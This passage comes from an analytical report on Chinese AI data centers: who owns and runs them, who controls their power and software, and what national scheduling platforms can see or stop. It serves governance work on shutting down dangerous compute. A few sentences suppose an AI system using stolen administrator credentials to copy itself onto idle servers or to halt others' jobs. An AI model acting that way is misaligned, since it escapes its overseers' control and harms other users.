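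Epoch AI's estimates, which count 8-bit calculations, have to be roughly halved to compare them with the official totals, because chips usually do about half as many 16-bit calculations a second. After that conversion, Huawei's campus had about 80 EFLOPS in August, more than half of Horinger's capacity, and VNET's had about 120 EFLOPS, around 70% of Ulanqab's. VNET's share looks too high for a city where Alibaba runs half the data centers. Electricity use also suggests a lower share. Ulanqab's data centers consumed 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, or about 0.9 gigawatts on average, and VNET's chips would account for roughly a quarter of that. The mismatch may arise because many of the city's other servers aren't AI machines, or because Epoch AI overestimated the number of chips. Even so, a few private campuses seem to hold much of the region's AI computing, which makes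 them easy to find. To shut them down, though, officials would have to go through Huawei, VNET or ByteDance, whose managers SASAC can't replace.

This is unlikely to change much with new deals. In August 2026, the region signed 12 projects worth 186 billion yuan with partners including China Telecom, Volcano Engine and the private chip company Cambricon. GDS, another private data-center company, has agreed to invest more than 30 billion yuan in Ulanqab over five years, according to BTW Media.

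Outside four pilot areas, foreign companies can own at most 50% of a data-center business, according to Dai's *How to Pick Your Hub*. They therefore normally have a Chinese partner whom officials could call.

### Guizhou and the eastern hubs

Guizhou has a similar mix. The province began courting data centers in 2013, and Tencent, Huawei and Apple all opened large ones in Gui'an, a new development area near the provincial capital. Hanso also lists China Mobile, China Telecom, two state banks and the appliance maker Midea among the hub's investors. Guizhou reached 55 EFLOPS in 2024 and was aiming for 150 by the end of 2025. Guizhou has had more trouble than Horinger filling its data centers. The Beijing industry association found that companies were using only 34–41% of the racks in Gui'an and two other western clusters, while Epoch AI cites a reported rate of about 76% for Horinger.

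In the east, ownership varies by site. At Zhangbei, in the mountains northwest of Beijing, Alibaba owns the chips and probably uses them itself, according to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026). In Wuhu, a city up the Yangtze from Shanghai, Huawei and all three carriers are building on the same former farmland, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers*. Wuhu is a better place than Ulanqab for the central government to test a shutdown procedure, because the government is the controlling shareholder of the three carriers.

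### Where the capacity is

Irene and Nick argue that East Data, West Computing mostly pushed data centers from rich eastern cities into the countryside around them. Beijing's went to Hebei, Shanghai's to nearby Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui, and Guangzhou's and Shenzhen's to cheaper parts of Guangdong. Shanghai, Zhejiang and Beijing come right after Guizhou and Inner Mongolia in the 2025 ranking of provinces by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), MIIT's research institute. Seven of the top ten are either Beijing or on the eastern seaboard.

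The NDRC had planned for some of this, and "data goes west" always oversimplified the original policy. In its 2021 plan, the NDRC gave the four urban hubs the job of organizing data centers in and around cities, and reserved only the other four for work from all over the country.

Officials describe the hubs more favorably. *Inner Mongolia flexing green computing, AI biz strengths* (Li and Yuan, 2026) presents the region as a leading national base for green computing that now wants to sell AI services abroad. Dai, a consultant, repeats official claims that the west has received more than 70% of new computing capacity and that the hubs supply about 80% of the country's intelligent computing. According to CAICT, 72.6% of the country's racks are in hub provinces.

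The figures for the hubs are consistent with Irene and Nick's argument, since Hebei, Jiangsu and Guangdong are all hub provinces. The claim that the west received more than 70% of new capacity is harder to reconcile with it. Inner Mongolia had 116 EFLOPS of intelligent computing in mid-2025, or 14.7% of the national total, according to China Daily (2025). It had 297 EFLOPS in May 2026, which was 13.6% of the national total a month later. If the counts are comparable, the region grew about as fast as the country and received about 13% of the new capacity. Other western provinces would have had to grow much faster for the west's share to exceed 70%.

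Sources also disagree about Inner Mongolia's rank. China Daily put it first in the country in July 2025, while CAICT put it fifth that year. They may have counted different things, such as total computing power and number of chips.

Ulanqab fits both accounts. Officials count it as part of the west, but it is only 350 kilometers from Beijing, and data gets there in about 4 milliseconds. Companies may be choosing it partly for the same reason they choose Hebei. It is also close enough for engineers to come from Beijing. Irene and Nick cite a 2021 survey that found 87.5% of China's data-center workers in the north, east and south of the country. Those regions exclude Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia but, in normal Chinese usage, include Inner Mongolia.

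A manager at Alibaba Cloud told Caixin that the work is splitting, with companies training models in the west, where energy is cheap, and running them in the east, close to users. He said clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips had moved inland to places like Ulanqab. If so, officials who wanted to stop a very large training run would look first at a few inland sites. To stop a finished model from answering users or acting for them, they would also have to reach data centers in eastern cities.

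### The power supply

Cheap electricity is the hubs' main attraction. Electricity for data centers costs about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Inner Mongolia, compared with 0.76 to 0.80 yuan around Beijing or Shanghai, according to a China Mobile manager quoted by Global Times. Alibaba claims that a one-gigawatt data center in Ulanqab saves 5 billion yuan a year. Such a center uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so at these prices the saving would be closer to 4 billion yuan.

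Huadian, another of the big state power companies, has built a 360-megawatt wind and solar project that supplies the cluster near Hohhot through a dedicated line rather than the public grid. Its local manager, Li Chao, said the project can deliver more than 700 million kilowatt-hours a year. He expected the second and third phases, which he put at 500 megawatts, to be complete by the end of 2026.

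Huadian controls the supply at the generating end. In a photo caption, Ma (2026), a commentary for the think tank Carnegie China, identifies the project's wind, solar and storage station as belonging to a Huadian subsidiary. It is less clear who operates the line, because neither Global Times nor Ma names the company that opens and closes its switches or the control room that can order it to. Huadian can presumably disconnect its station, and the data centers can presumably disconnect themselves. The regional grid company might also have a say, for instance if it balances the project's output against the rest of the supply.

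Control of the line may not matter much for a shutdown. Spread over a year, 700 million kilowatt-hours averages only 80 megawatts, less than half of what the chips on Huawei's campus draw. Wind and solar output also falls to almost nothing on a calm night. The data centers must therefore have another source, most likely the public grid, and would switch to it if someone disconnected the line.

The final power switches are often on private land. Volcano Engine's design includes its own 110-kilovolt substation, and Huawei planned several for its site, according to China Daily's *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023). Staff at these substations could cut power to a single building, whereas the grid company might have to cut off the whole campus. Inner Mongolia's 2024 rules encourage data centers to use "grid-forming" storage, batteries that can keep a local network stable without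 help from the main grid. Like backup generators, these batteries could keep a campus running for some time after the grid supply is cut.

### Using machines in another region

Hohhot's scheduling platform has links to Beijing, Wuhu and Guizhou, according to Lian (2026). Writing in a newspaper of the National Bureau of Statistics, Lian says that users in the east hardly notice the distance when the network is good. But the network isn't always good, and it is expensive. Hanso reports that a one-gigabit private line costs about 160,000 yuan a month and accounts for 75% of the total cost of some jobs.

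Chongqing is helping to build capacity outside the eight hubs, in the far-western region of Xinjiang. In its June 2026 plan, the city government supports companies that take part, on market terms, in a "Chongqing (Xinjiang)" computing base with clusters of 10,000 chips or more. It also wants a fast data link with two separate routes, so that one break in the fiber would not interrupt service. By 2027, the city hopes to have 100 EFLOPS of intelligent computing that it can schedule, up from 30 in 2025, but the plan does not give a separate figure for Xinjiang.

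Chongqing's Big Data Development Bureau and its Development and Reform Commission are responsible for the policy, but the city doesn't name anyone in Xinjiang who is responsible for the machines. The phrase "on market terms" suggests that the companies will settle that responsibility in contracts, including who runs the servers and who is on call at night.

Suppose a Chongqing company is training a model in a Xinjiang data center and officials want it to stop. The Chongqing bureaus can tell the company to end the job. If the company refuses or has lost control of the job, the data center's operator would have to stop it. The Chongqing bureaus have no authority of their own in Xinjiang, so they would have to ask the Xinjiang government or a ministry in Beijing for help. Cutting the data link wouldn't be enough, because a training job can continue without it once the data is on site.

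Xinjiang also has more than one authority responsible for data centers. According to Hanso, the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organization that is part company and part paramilitary force and governs several cities, was responsible for 37 data centers in 2025 and was building ten more. He doesn't connect them to Chongqing's project, but an official looking for the project's machines would need to know whether those machines were on Corps land.

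In the security section of its plan, Chongqing's city government proposes management rules and a monitoring system for the computing facilities in its own cluster, along with regular security drills in key industries. It has not announced any joint drill with the operators in Xinjiang.

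## Who runs the centers that local governments paid for?

A local government that pays for an AI data center can have one of its own companies run it, or bring in a carrier, an equipment maker or a private cloud firm. It is usually clear who built a center and sometimes clear who runs it, but rarely clear who holds the administrator accounts. Many of these centers have had trouble finding customers, which means the state would have less computing to shut down, but may push owners to accept tenants they know little about.

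### A city company in charge

In the simplest arrangement, a city-owned company buys the servers, hires the engineers and sells the computing. Wenzhou, on the coast of Zhejiang province, seems close to this arrangement. The city's data company, Wenzhou Data Group, put its AI computing center into service, according to a November 2025 CAICT report on how well China's AI data centers serve their users (*人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*). In early 2025 the group and two other companies launched a service based on the Chinese AI model DeepSeek, which customers can rent, fine-tune or install privately.

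CAICT does not say who maintains the Wenzhou servers or who supplied the control plane. If the group's own engineers maintain the servers, the city could probably stop a job by calling the company, whose managers it can replace. If a contractor maintains them, the company would then have to call the contractor, and how quickly the contractor had to respond would depend on the contract.

A city company that builds a center doesn't necessarily run it. Yuan reported for the trade outlet JW Insights that the state-owned Fuzhou Electronics & Information Group built the Fujian Artificial Intelligence Computing Center, which was due to grow from 105 to 400 PFLOPS. It is unclear whether the group also runs the center day to day.

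Some local state companies build computing centers mainly for their own use. Yunnan's provincial transport company has a 100-PFLOPS center where it runs AI models for planning, building and maintaining roads. Because the owner is also the main user, officials would need to persuade only one organization to end a job. But CAICT says the center can also support around ten thousand transport and government systems, so cutting the power to the building could also disrupt services that have nothing to do with AI.

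### A district bureau and a carrier

The Siming Intelligent Computing Center is in a software park in Xiamen, a port city in Fujian. The district's science and technology bureau developed it with China Mobile's Xiamen branch, according to the Fujian Provincial People's Government. The center accounts for more than 2,200 of the city's 2,660 PFLOPS of public computing capacity, or about 83%.

The 2,200 PFLOPS include "self-built and integrated resources". "Integrated" probably means that some of the machines belong to other organizations and the center only sells time on them. This would fit a 2024 notice from Xiamen's city government, which encouraged private investment in computing and called for unified scheduling of public AI computing built by different organizations. If so, the center could probably stop only the jobs it had placed on those machines, as with the machines connected to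 Xirang.

It is also unclear whether the bureau, a district company or China Mobile owns the servers that the partners built themselves. China Mobile's branch is the most likely operator because it has the network and the engineers, but it may depend on a supplier for the control plane. In Shandong province, for example, China Mobile has a pool of 1,024 Chinese AI cards (chips mounted on circuit boards) that runs on resource-management software from the equipment maker ZTE, according to CAICT.

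How Siming could stop a customer depends partly on which service the customer bought. One of Siming's six modules lets customers use ready-made AI models without logging in to a server. The center could cut off one of these customers by closing the account, and the model would stay available to everyone else. If the model itself were dangerous, staff would have to take it offline for all its users.

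The district may know more about its tenants than most owners do, because it helps pay their bills. The city and district governments cover up to 60% of a company's computing costs, and companies that spend at least 50,000 yuan a year can get another 10% back, up to 250,000 yuan. Companies presumably have to show what they bought to get the money, so their claims would give officials a list of customers and their spending. The list would not include customers who never applied, or show which chips a customer was using at a given moment.

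A carrier can also provide people to watch a center at night and on holidays. At China Telecom's center in Qingyang, a city in the Gansu hub, more than 3,000 sensors send data on temperature, humidity and equipment to a control room. Over the Spring Festival holiday, the company had a specialist in charge and someone watching the screens, according to 环球网. It is unclear whether local government paid for any of this center, and the sensors track the building and its equipment rather than customers' jobs. But staff already on site could act on an order much faster than engineers driving in from town.

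### Sugon in Zhengzhou

The national supercomputing internet is a network through which researchers and companies rent time on computers around the country. Its "core node" officially began operating in July 2026 in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, after a trial that began in February, according to Wu's *Core node of national supercomputing network goes online in Zhengzhou* (2026). The hardware comes from Sugon, a server maker that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Sugon had 60,000 AI cards running there in April, according to ECNS's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026), and 100,000 by July.

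Sugon probably runs the node as well. Cao Zhiguang, a vice president of Sugon's Henan subsidiary, explained to Xinhua how the node shares out work, in a feature that 贵阳日报 (2026) printed. Sugon also announced the cluster's completion, and Li Bin, one of its senior vice presidents, explained the system to a reporter for China Securities Journal's *探访国家超算互联网核心节点* (2026). But Sun Wei, an expert at the node's "engineering center", told Henan Daily's *算力，凭什么“选中”郑州？* (2026) that "we" can manage 100,000 cards in one network. That center could be a Sugon team or a separate public body.

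The node's owner is even less clear. Zhengzhou also has a National Supercomputing Center, with its own director and an older machine called Songshan, but that doesn't mean the center owns the node. The Ministry of Science and Technology may also have a say, because that ministry, rather than MIIT or the NDRC, guided the construction of the supercomputing internet.

If Sugon is the operator, it controls an unusual number of layers, because it also designed the machine and spent three years developing the high-speed network that connects the cards. Most operators would have to call the manufacturer if something went badly wrong, but here the manufacturer's engineers would already be in charge. They should therefore be able to carry out an order more quickly. Sugon would also be hard to replace if its engineers made a mistake or lost control of the management software.

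The node is easy to find. Its 100,000-card system occupies a 2,000-square-meter facility in a single building, according to Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* (2026). A job that used all the cards at once would also be easy to disrupt. According to Henan Daily, a small delay or fault in any one card can spread and impair the whole system. Interrupting such a job might therefore mean disconnecting only a small part of the system, although the software could try to restart the job on the remaining cards.

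The node offers outside users more than 100,000 cards, about 40% of the 250,000 on the whole network (Global Times, 2026). Most customers need far fewer. The network has more than 1.4 million registered users, and Sugon says the new system will serve individuals as well as universities, research institutes and companies (Wang and Ma, 2026, *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*).

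Its online shop, SCNet, also offers bare-metal servers, which are whole machines without the provider's usual layer of software. The operator can switch off a bare-metal server, but it may not be able to see what the customer is running. It would need other evidence to work out which server to switch off, such as unusual network traffic or a tip from the customer.

### Huawei's chips and Baidu's software

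The Chongqing Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center has set up its Huawei Ascend hardware to run six versions of a DeepSeek model, according to CAICT. It is unclear who owns or operates the center. Huawei's engineers probably help with faults, since Ascend chips depend on Huawei's CANN software, but such support does not amount to daily control. A center's use of Huawei chips is therefore not enough to show that Huawei runs it.

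CAICT says that Baidu, a private internet company, helps build and run some local centers and supplies software that filters what users type and what the models answer. These filters could block dangerous requests to a chatbot, but they would be much less useful against an AI agent running on a rented server, because its traffic might never pass through them.

Baidu's software can also manage the machines. The state-owned carmaker Changan built a 1.42-EFLOPS center with Baidu, whose platform allocates computing and storage across the center's clusters. Changan answers to the central government rather than a city, but a city that hired Baidu could also end up with a private contractor's software controlling its center. CAICT does not say whether Changan's staff could stop every job without Baidu's help.

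| Center | Owner | Operator | Maintenance staff | Holder of the control plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenzhou | Probably Wenzhou Data Group | Probably Wenzhou Data Group | Unclear | Unclear |
| Siming, Xiamen | Unclear | Probably China Mobile's Xiamen branch | Unclear | Unclear |
| Core node, Zhengzhou | Unclear | Probably Sugon | Probably Sugon | Probably Sugon |
| Ascend center, Chongqing | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, probably with Huawei's support | Unclear |
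| Changan center | Probably Changan | Unclear | Unclear | Baidu supplies the platform; unclear who has the top-level accounts |

City officials may be able to fill some of these gaps from their contracts. They would need to do so before an emergency, because the company that owns a center may not know which contractor's engineer is on duty at the time.

### Building first and finding users later

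According to CAICT, how heavily AI data centers are used varies widely, especially among those led by local governments or state-asset platforms, which are companies through which governments hold property and make investments. CAICT describes the underlying problem as "heavy on building, light on operating". It says the problem is now easing, partly because the governments, state companies, technology suppliers and software developers involved are getting clearer about who is responsible for what.

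An employee of a Chinese AI chip start-up said that provinces gave little thought to how a data center would operate once it was built, according to Che (2024), in *China sees glut of AI data centres*. Suppliers get paid for servers whether or not anyone uses them, and Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Center, a government research body, warned that many places were following their suppliers' sales plans rather than demand.

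In 2024 a construction company from the southern province of Hainan agreed with Jixi, a coal-mining city in the northeast, to invest 14 billion yuan in a data center. Tencent Cloud, Sugon and the chip start-up Enflame were to be among the suppliers. The construction company would probably have to hire others to run the machines.

Many local centers are also too small for the customers who need the most computing. CAICT says training a large general-purpose model from scratch takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips with at least 1 EFLOPS. A center of around 100 PFLOPS, a tenth of that, can fine-tune a model with ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) or answer users' requests. An AI company can't rent ten such centers in place of one large one, because the chips would need very fast links between them. Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, told Che that idle centers tended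 to be too small or too far from the biggest cities.

The chips can also put customers off. Officials quietly told many government-backed centers to prefer Chinese chips, which were harder to combine into large clusters and worked with only certain models. A company whose software ran on Nvidia chips might have to rewrite part of it before using the local center. A good operator could help with that, but builders often lacked the skills for complex AI work, according to Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024).

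### Empty centers and scarce chips

Data centers were underused before the AI boom. In April 2022, 中国电子报 reported that large data centers in western China had never had enough customers, even though Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had begun building them six or seven years earlier. Reuters found in 2025 that many AI centers were idle or running far below capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*.

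| Period | Facilities | Reported use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Data centers in western China | Under 50% of racks filled | 中国电子报 |
| About late 2024 | An AI center in a western city | Under 50% of racks filled; under 30% of installed servers' capacity used | Science and Technology Daily, cited by Irene and Nick |
| 2025 | Many data centers | 20–30% load | Reuters, relayed by Tom's Hardware |
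| January 2023 to 2025 | Ningbo AI supercomputing center | Over 80% | CAICT |
| 2025 | Lichuan center, three months after going online | Over 80% | CAICT |
| Since 2024 | Gansu Yisuan's cluster in Qingyang | Nearly 80% | 环球网 |
| July 2026 | The supercomputing internet as a whole | "Full load", up from under 50% | Sugon's Cao, in 贵阳日报 |

Racks are the frames that hold servers, so a low rack figure means that much of the hall is empty. A low server figure means that servers already paid for are little used. Both figures were low at the western center. Assuming all its racks would hold similar servers, the center was using less than 15% of its planned capacity, yet it cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

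Even a "full" center runs below its maximum speed. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, and CAICT considers 40–50% of the theoretical maximum a good result when training a model. A customer may also rent a cluster for a month and leave it idle for a week. The center would still count the cluster as sold, but measuring the chips' activity would give a much lower number.

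By 2026 officials and companies were describing a shortage of computing capacity. Average daily use of AI models in China passed 140 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in March 2026, more than 1,000 times the level two years earlier. 贵阳日报 reported that the country's AI computing capacity had grown 2.5-fold in a year. The two growth rates aren't directly comparable, because they cover different periods and some tokens take more computing than others, but some of the centers that were empty in 2024 have probably found customers since. China Telecom and China Mobile say more than 90% of their AI capacity is in use.

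The planners removed some of the weakest projects. More than 100 data-center projects were canceled in the 18 months before Reuters' report, compared with 11 in 2023. The NDRC also banned small computing facilities funded by local authorities and began checking for purchase contracts before projects went ahead. Having fewer weak projects should raise the average use rate, even if the remaining centers gain no customers.

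Large, well-run clusters can be in short supply even while smaller centers sit empty. An AI company that needs 10,000 closely connected chips gains little from a few hundred idle ones outside a distant city, especially if they don't run its software. The high usage figures also come mostly from operators or from centers that officials hold up as successes, such as Lichuan's, which CAICT chose as one of its model cases for 2025. Subsidies also raise use. A company in Xiamen that gets 60% of its bill back might buy much less computing at full price.

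Idle capacity has probably shrunk since 2025 without disappearing. The amount that remains is harder to estimate, because no recent count of use at local centers separates empty racks, unsold chips and chips that are rented but inactive.

### What idle machines and debt mean for stopping compute

If the western center's figures were typical, officials could turn off most of a center's servers in an emergency without interrupting anyone's work, because those servers would be idle. They could also turn them off in advance, when a center expected no customers, and save electricity.

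Idle servers are more of a risk if they stay switched on. An AI system that had obtained an administrator's password could start copies of itself on them, and a small team with few customers might not notice for days. But a sudden jump in power use should stand out more at a quiet center than at a busy one, if someone is checking.

Local governments are using subsidies and special bonds to build AI computing centers, according to Caixin's *For China's Local Governments, AI Won't Replace Real Estate* (2026), a commentary that calls the hoped-for growth and tax revenue a mirage. Its photo shows the Yangtze River Delta (Wuhu) Intelligent Computing Center, in an industrial park in the city of Wuhu. It is unclear who owns or runs the center, or whether it has debts of its own.

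Governments are supposed to repay special bonds from the income of the projects the bonds fund, so an empty center makes the debt harder to repay. Its owner would have a strong reason to rent chips to almost anyone who would pay, including a company that planned to sublet them. The owner might then know little about who was using its machines. This is an inference, not a documented practice at centers funded by local governments.

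The evidence for parts of such a chain is better elsewhere. Hongjing, for example, sublets servers that it rents. 环球网 reports that the company Gansu Yisuan has a 2,500-PFLOPS cluster in Qingyang and that the cluster's customers include a computing-cloud business. If that business resells the capacity, Yisuan would not necessarily know who the final customers are. There is no sign that local government paid for this cluster, but a city-owned center could easily sell capacity in the same way.

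CAICT also encourages centers to join scheduling platforms, which can help fill idle machines by bringing in customers from other regions. Wuxi's city platform had sold 17 companies 24 million yuan of computing from 20 data centers, some of them outside the city. But a center's owner may have to ask the platform's operator who these customers are, unless the platform passes on their details with each job.

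How a center charges also affects how well it can know its customers. CAICT surveyed prices and found that centers usually rent computing by the machine and month for training large models, and by the card and hour for fine-tuning or running models. A customer renting hundreds of machines for several months will normally have a contract and a named contact, but one renting eight cards for an afternoon may have only an account and a phone number, and could be gone before officials trace the job.

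Dalian's AI computing center, in northeastern China, serves 174 research teams and 55 companies and has 229 main accounts, apparently one for each customer. An operator with a list like that could find the account behind a job and close it. But a reseller might have a single account for all its customers, and the center would then have to cut off all of them or wait for the reseller to identify the job to stop.

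## What can the national platforms see, and what can they control?

Officials in China can see far more computing capacity than they can direct. At the end of 2025 they could schedule jobs on about 7% of the country's AI computing, and by August 2026 a national platform was connected to about 70%, probably for monitoring in most cases. No published rule or technical description gives any platform the power to end a job against the operator's will. A regional platform in Sichuan comes closest, because it can cancel cloud resources that a carrier has opened to it.

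### Several platforms, several operators

MIIT's main monitoring tool is the China Computing Platform, which CAICT has been developing with companies since 2017. By August 2025 it had ten provincial branches and more than 1,000 registered companies, and its developers described it as a single ledger of the country's computing resources, according to Huanqiu. In January 2026 MIIT told provinces and key computing companies to start sending their data to the platform automatically. They are to join in two batches, and MIIT wants all 31 provincial-level regions covered by the end of 2026, according to state broadcaster CCTV.

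The NDA reports figures for a different system, the trial platform for the national integrated computing network, which both monitors and schedules. Global Times (2026) summarizes the NDA's report without naming the platform's operator.

MIIT is also building a system for finding and renting machines across company and provincial lines. Its 2025 action plan (*算力互联互通行动计划*) puts a national service platform at the top to issue identification codes, monitor operations and publish market information. Regional nodes pool the machines of many providers in one area, and industry nodes pool those of companies with machines all over the country, such as the carriers. Both kinds of node match customers with machines. By September 2026, officials had approved 17 regional nodes, according to China Daily. Ministry staff probably don't run the nodes, even though they are officially called "national" nodes.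 CAICT, which led the design work, writes in *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (January 2026) that local companies, public institutions and leading firms in an industry operate such platforms.

The national supercomputing internet, whose core node is in Zhengzhou, had connected more than 30 large centers by August 2025. It grew out of scientific computing and has its own technical standards. Cao Zhennan, an expert at a national research center for high-performance computers, told Huanqiu that each user was running work at about three centers at the same time on average. Stopping such a user would therefore require action at several sites, even though the user had reached them through a single network.

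Cities and provinces have platforms too. Shanghai has at least two: a municipal one for monitoring and scheduling, and the regional node for the Yangtze River Delta. INESA, a state-owned electronics group in the city, showed a third at a 2025 trade fair. That platform offered more than 18 EFLOPS from 15 providers, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025). Some machines may well be on all three platforms.

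| System | Who runs it | What it does | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Computing Platform | Probably CAICT, with provincial branches | Monitoring | All 31 provincial-level regions and key companies by the end of 2026 (target) |
| Trial platform for the national computing network | Unclear; the NDA reports its figures | Monitoring and scheduling | 1,129 facilities monitored and 110 EFLOPS schedulable (end of 2025) |
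| MIIT's national service platform | Unclear; CAICT led the design | Identification codes, monitoring, market information | 136 providers with 117 EFLOPS (December 2025) |
| Regional nodes | Local companies and public institutions | Registering machines and matching them with jobs | 17 nodes approved (September 2026) |
| National supercomputing internet | Unclear; a consortium of more than 200 members | Scheduling and online sales | More than 30 large centers (August 2025) |
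| Shanghai's municipal platform | Unclear; the city's data bureau oversees recruitment | Monitoring and scheduling | Not public |

An official looking for a suspicious job might have to ask several of these bodies, each with a different list of machines.

### From registration to a running job

Suppose a private data-center company in Shanghai has 200 idle AI chips, and a hospital wants 64 of them for three days to fine-tune a model that reads scans.

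The company first registers its machines, stating their type, performance, location and status. The platform checks that the machines are real, that the information is complete and that nobody has registered them already. Each resource then gets an identification code. According to MIIT, the code should cover the resource's owner, industry, location, type and specifications. In CAICT's design, the code can identify a city, a server or a single chip. Gateway software at the data center lets the platform look up which resources are available.

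The hospital, or a service company acting for it, writes a file that lists the chips and memory the job needs, where its data is and any preferences, such as a low price. The file gets a unique job number. The platform then picks a site much as Xirang does, using the codes to find suitable machines. On Hubei's regional platform, for example, customers can ask for the cheapest or fastest option, or for machines that run on renewable power.

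The data then moves to the chosen center, the job starts, and the center reports the job's progress to the platform. CAICT's design has no separate step in which the operator approves each job. The operator seems to consent earlier, when it connects its machines and decides which ones to offer. The operator's own control plane still has to start the job, so the operator could presumably refuse one.

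If every platform kept good records, officials in an emergency could use the job number to find out who had ordered a job placed this way and where it was running. CAICT wants schedulers to use the numbers to register, monitor and track jobs from start to finish. But a customer who signs a contract directly with the data center, or a company using its own machines, doesn't need a number from any platform.

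Jobs already move between provinces through such platforms. A start-up that grew out of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used Shenzhen's city platform to find machines in Guizhou and trained a large model on them, according to CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (April 2026). Presumably, the platform kept a record of the order while staff in Guizhou had physical control of the machines.

### Who can end the job

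CAICT describes how to register machines, match jobs, move data and report progress, but not how to end a job. It says only that jobs should be "monitorable" and "manageable" while they run. The hospital, as tenant, and the data center, as operator, could each end the job. The platform could probably cancel it too, if the data center's software accepted a cancel command from outside.

How much a platform can do depends on how much access the operator has given it. CAICT lists several levels at which a platform can take over the management of machines, from business operations down to whole clusters and bare hardware, but doesn't say what each level allows. At the lowest level, a platform might hold administrator rights, which would give it much more control than a listing service has.

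Sichuan is the clearest example of the difference between seeing capacity and controlling it. The regional platform and China Mobile started with "shallow access", in which a gateway reports the carrier's total capacity in the province and how much is in use. They connected more than 540 PFLOPS this way. They then set up "deep access" for China Mobile's public cloud, which lets the platform open and cancel resources as well as see them. More than ten customers, including a logistics group, have ordered computing online through the partnership, according to CAICT.

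Canceling a customer's resources should stop whatever is running on them, so the platform could use deep access to shut down workloads. But 540 PFLOPS is less than 1% of China Mobile's national AI capacity, and the part with deep access may be smaller still. The platform can use only the commands that China Mobile has registered with it, and the cancel command would stop working if the carrier withdrew the platform's credentials or disconnected the gateway. CAICT presents the function as a way to sell cloud services and doesn't mention using it against an unwilling operator.

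Hubei's platform similarly lets customers manage cloud resources through their "full life cycle", which normally includes deleting them. However, a platform administrator might not be able to use this function on a customer's behalf.

Giving platforms stronger access would also bring risks. A platform that could cancel jobs in every province would be an attractive target. An attacker, or an AI system that had obtained the right passwords, could use it to stop other people's work.

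### Joining is mostly voluntary

In June 2026, Shanghai's data bureau and the city's communications administration invited companies to become "computing ecosystem partners" of the municipal platform and the regional node. Companies had less than two weeks to apply as suppliers, users or builders of the platforms. Suppliers had to promise to connect to the platforms, report the type and scale of their computing resources, and provide a stable service, normally for at least a year. In return they would get introductions to customers and might receive money or other support.

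Companies can decline this offer. The notice sets no penalty for staying out and gives the city no power to end a supplier's jobs. A promise of stable service might even make a supplier more reluctant to interrupt a customer, although the terms don't specify what should happen in an emergency.

Shanghai is using "strong supervision" of operational safety to push computing centers into the regional system, according to CAICT. It also treats scheduling as a new type of business that companies have to file with the authorities. A company that depends on the city for permits may find it hard to refuse to join. Governments can also use payments to get companies to join, and Inner Mongolia pays them to connect.

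MIIT describes its interconnection plan as "market-led" and promoted by government. The plan applies only to "public" computing, which MIIT describes as resources with different owners that others can search for and use. "Public" probably means for sale to outside customers rather than state-owned. If so, a cluster that ByteDance or DeepSeek built only for itself could stay outside the system.

Companies have less choice about reporting. For MIIT's count of 2024 capacity, Shanghai's economy and informatization commission (上海市经济信息化委, 2025) told companies to register every center with more than 100 standard racks through the China Computing Platform. A few months later, the NDRC, MIIT and the NDA ordered another count, of capacity as of March 31, 2025. The Shanghai commission warned in its notice for that count that it would trace errors and hold companies to account. Holding two counts so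 close together suggests the ministries did not yet have one set of figures they all trusted.

Both counts cover facilities rather than computing jobs. The March 2025 count covered investment, racks, energy efficiency, the number of chips and how many of them were Chinese. This would help officials find large clusters, but not learn which customers were using them or for what.

### From 110 EFLOPS to 70%

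The trial platform was monitoring 1,129 computing facilities at the end of 2025, according to the NDA's report. It could schedule 110 EFLOPS, equivalent to 6.9% of the national total of 1,590 EFLOPS of intelligent computing.

The 110 EFLOPS may not all be AI chips. Global Times calls it "computing power" and says it supports the economy, scientific research and government services, so some of it could be ordinary processors or supercomputers. Shenzhen's platform lists about 17,000 PFLOPS of intelligent computing, 500 of general-purpose computing and 2 of supercomputing, which makes AI chips 97% of its total. In the eight national hubs, intelligent computing was 80.8% of capacity in early 2025, according to CAICT. If the trial platform's AI share is between those two figures, it could schedule about 89 to 107 EFLOPS of AI computing, or 5.6% to 6.7% of the national total. Global Times also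 doesn't give a precision for the 110 EFLOPS, and the platform's share of the national total would be higher if the figure was in FP32.

MIIT's service platform had connected a similar amount by December 2025, 117 EFLOPS from 136 providers. The two figures may overlap, because a provider can connect to both platforms. CAICT puts the number of computing providers in the country at more than 7,000, so MIIT's platform had connected fewer than 2% of them. Those providers must have been larger than average, because the platform's share of capacity was much higher than its share of providers.

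Connected machines may also do little work for outsiders. By the time of CAICT's January report, the three carriers' trial networks had linked more than 60 outside providers and sold about 16 million card-hours in total. A card-hour is one AI chip working for one hour, so a single cluster of 10,000 chips could have done all that work in about 67 days.

By August 2026 the reported reach was much greater. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) says that about 70% of the country's intelligent computing was connected to the national "monitoring and distribution platform", which may be the trial platform under a newer name. The country had 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June, so 70% would be about 1,530 EFLOPS.

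The platform is very unlikely to be able to schedule all of that. Its schedulable capacity would have had to grow about fourteenfold in little more than half a year, though the technical problems of scheduling had changed little. The platform probably monitors most of the 70% without being able to schedule it. If so, officials would know where a large majority of China's AI chips were but would be unable to send them commands.

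At a conference in September, MIIT announced that China had achieved "integrated, coordinated monitoring" of computing nationwide, according to China Daily. The ministry made the announcement more than three months before its own deadline and did not give a percentage. It could have meant that every province was sending data, which is easier than covering every data center. Zhong Zhihong, MIIT's chief engineer, said at the conference that the ministry would keep improving its monitoring.

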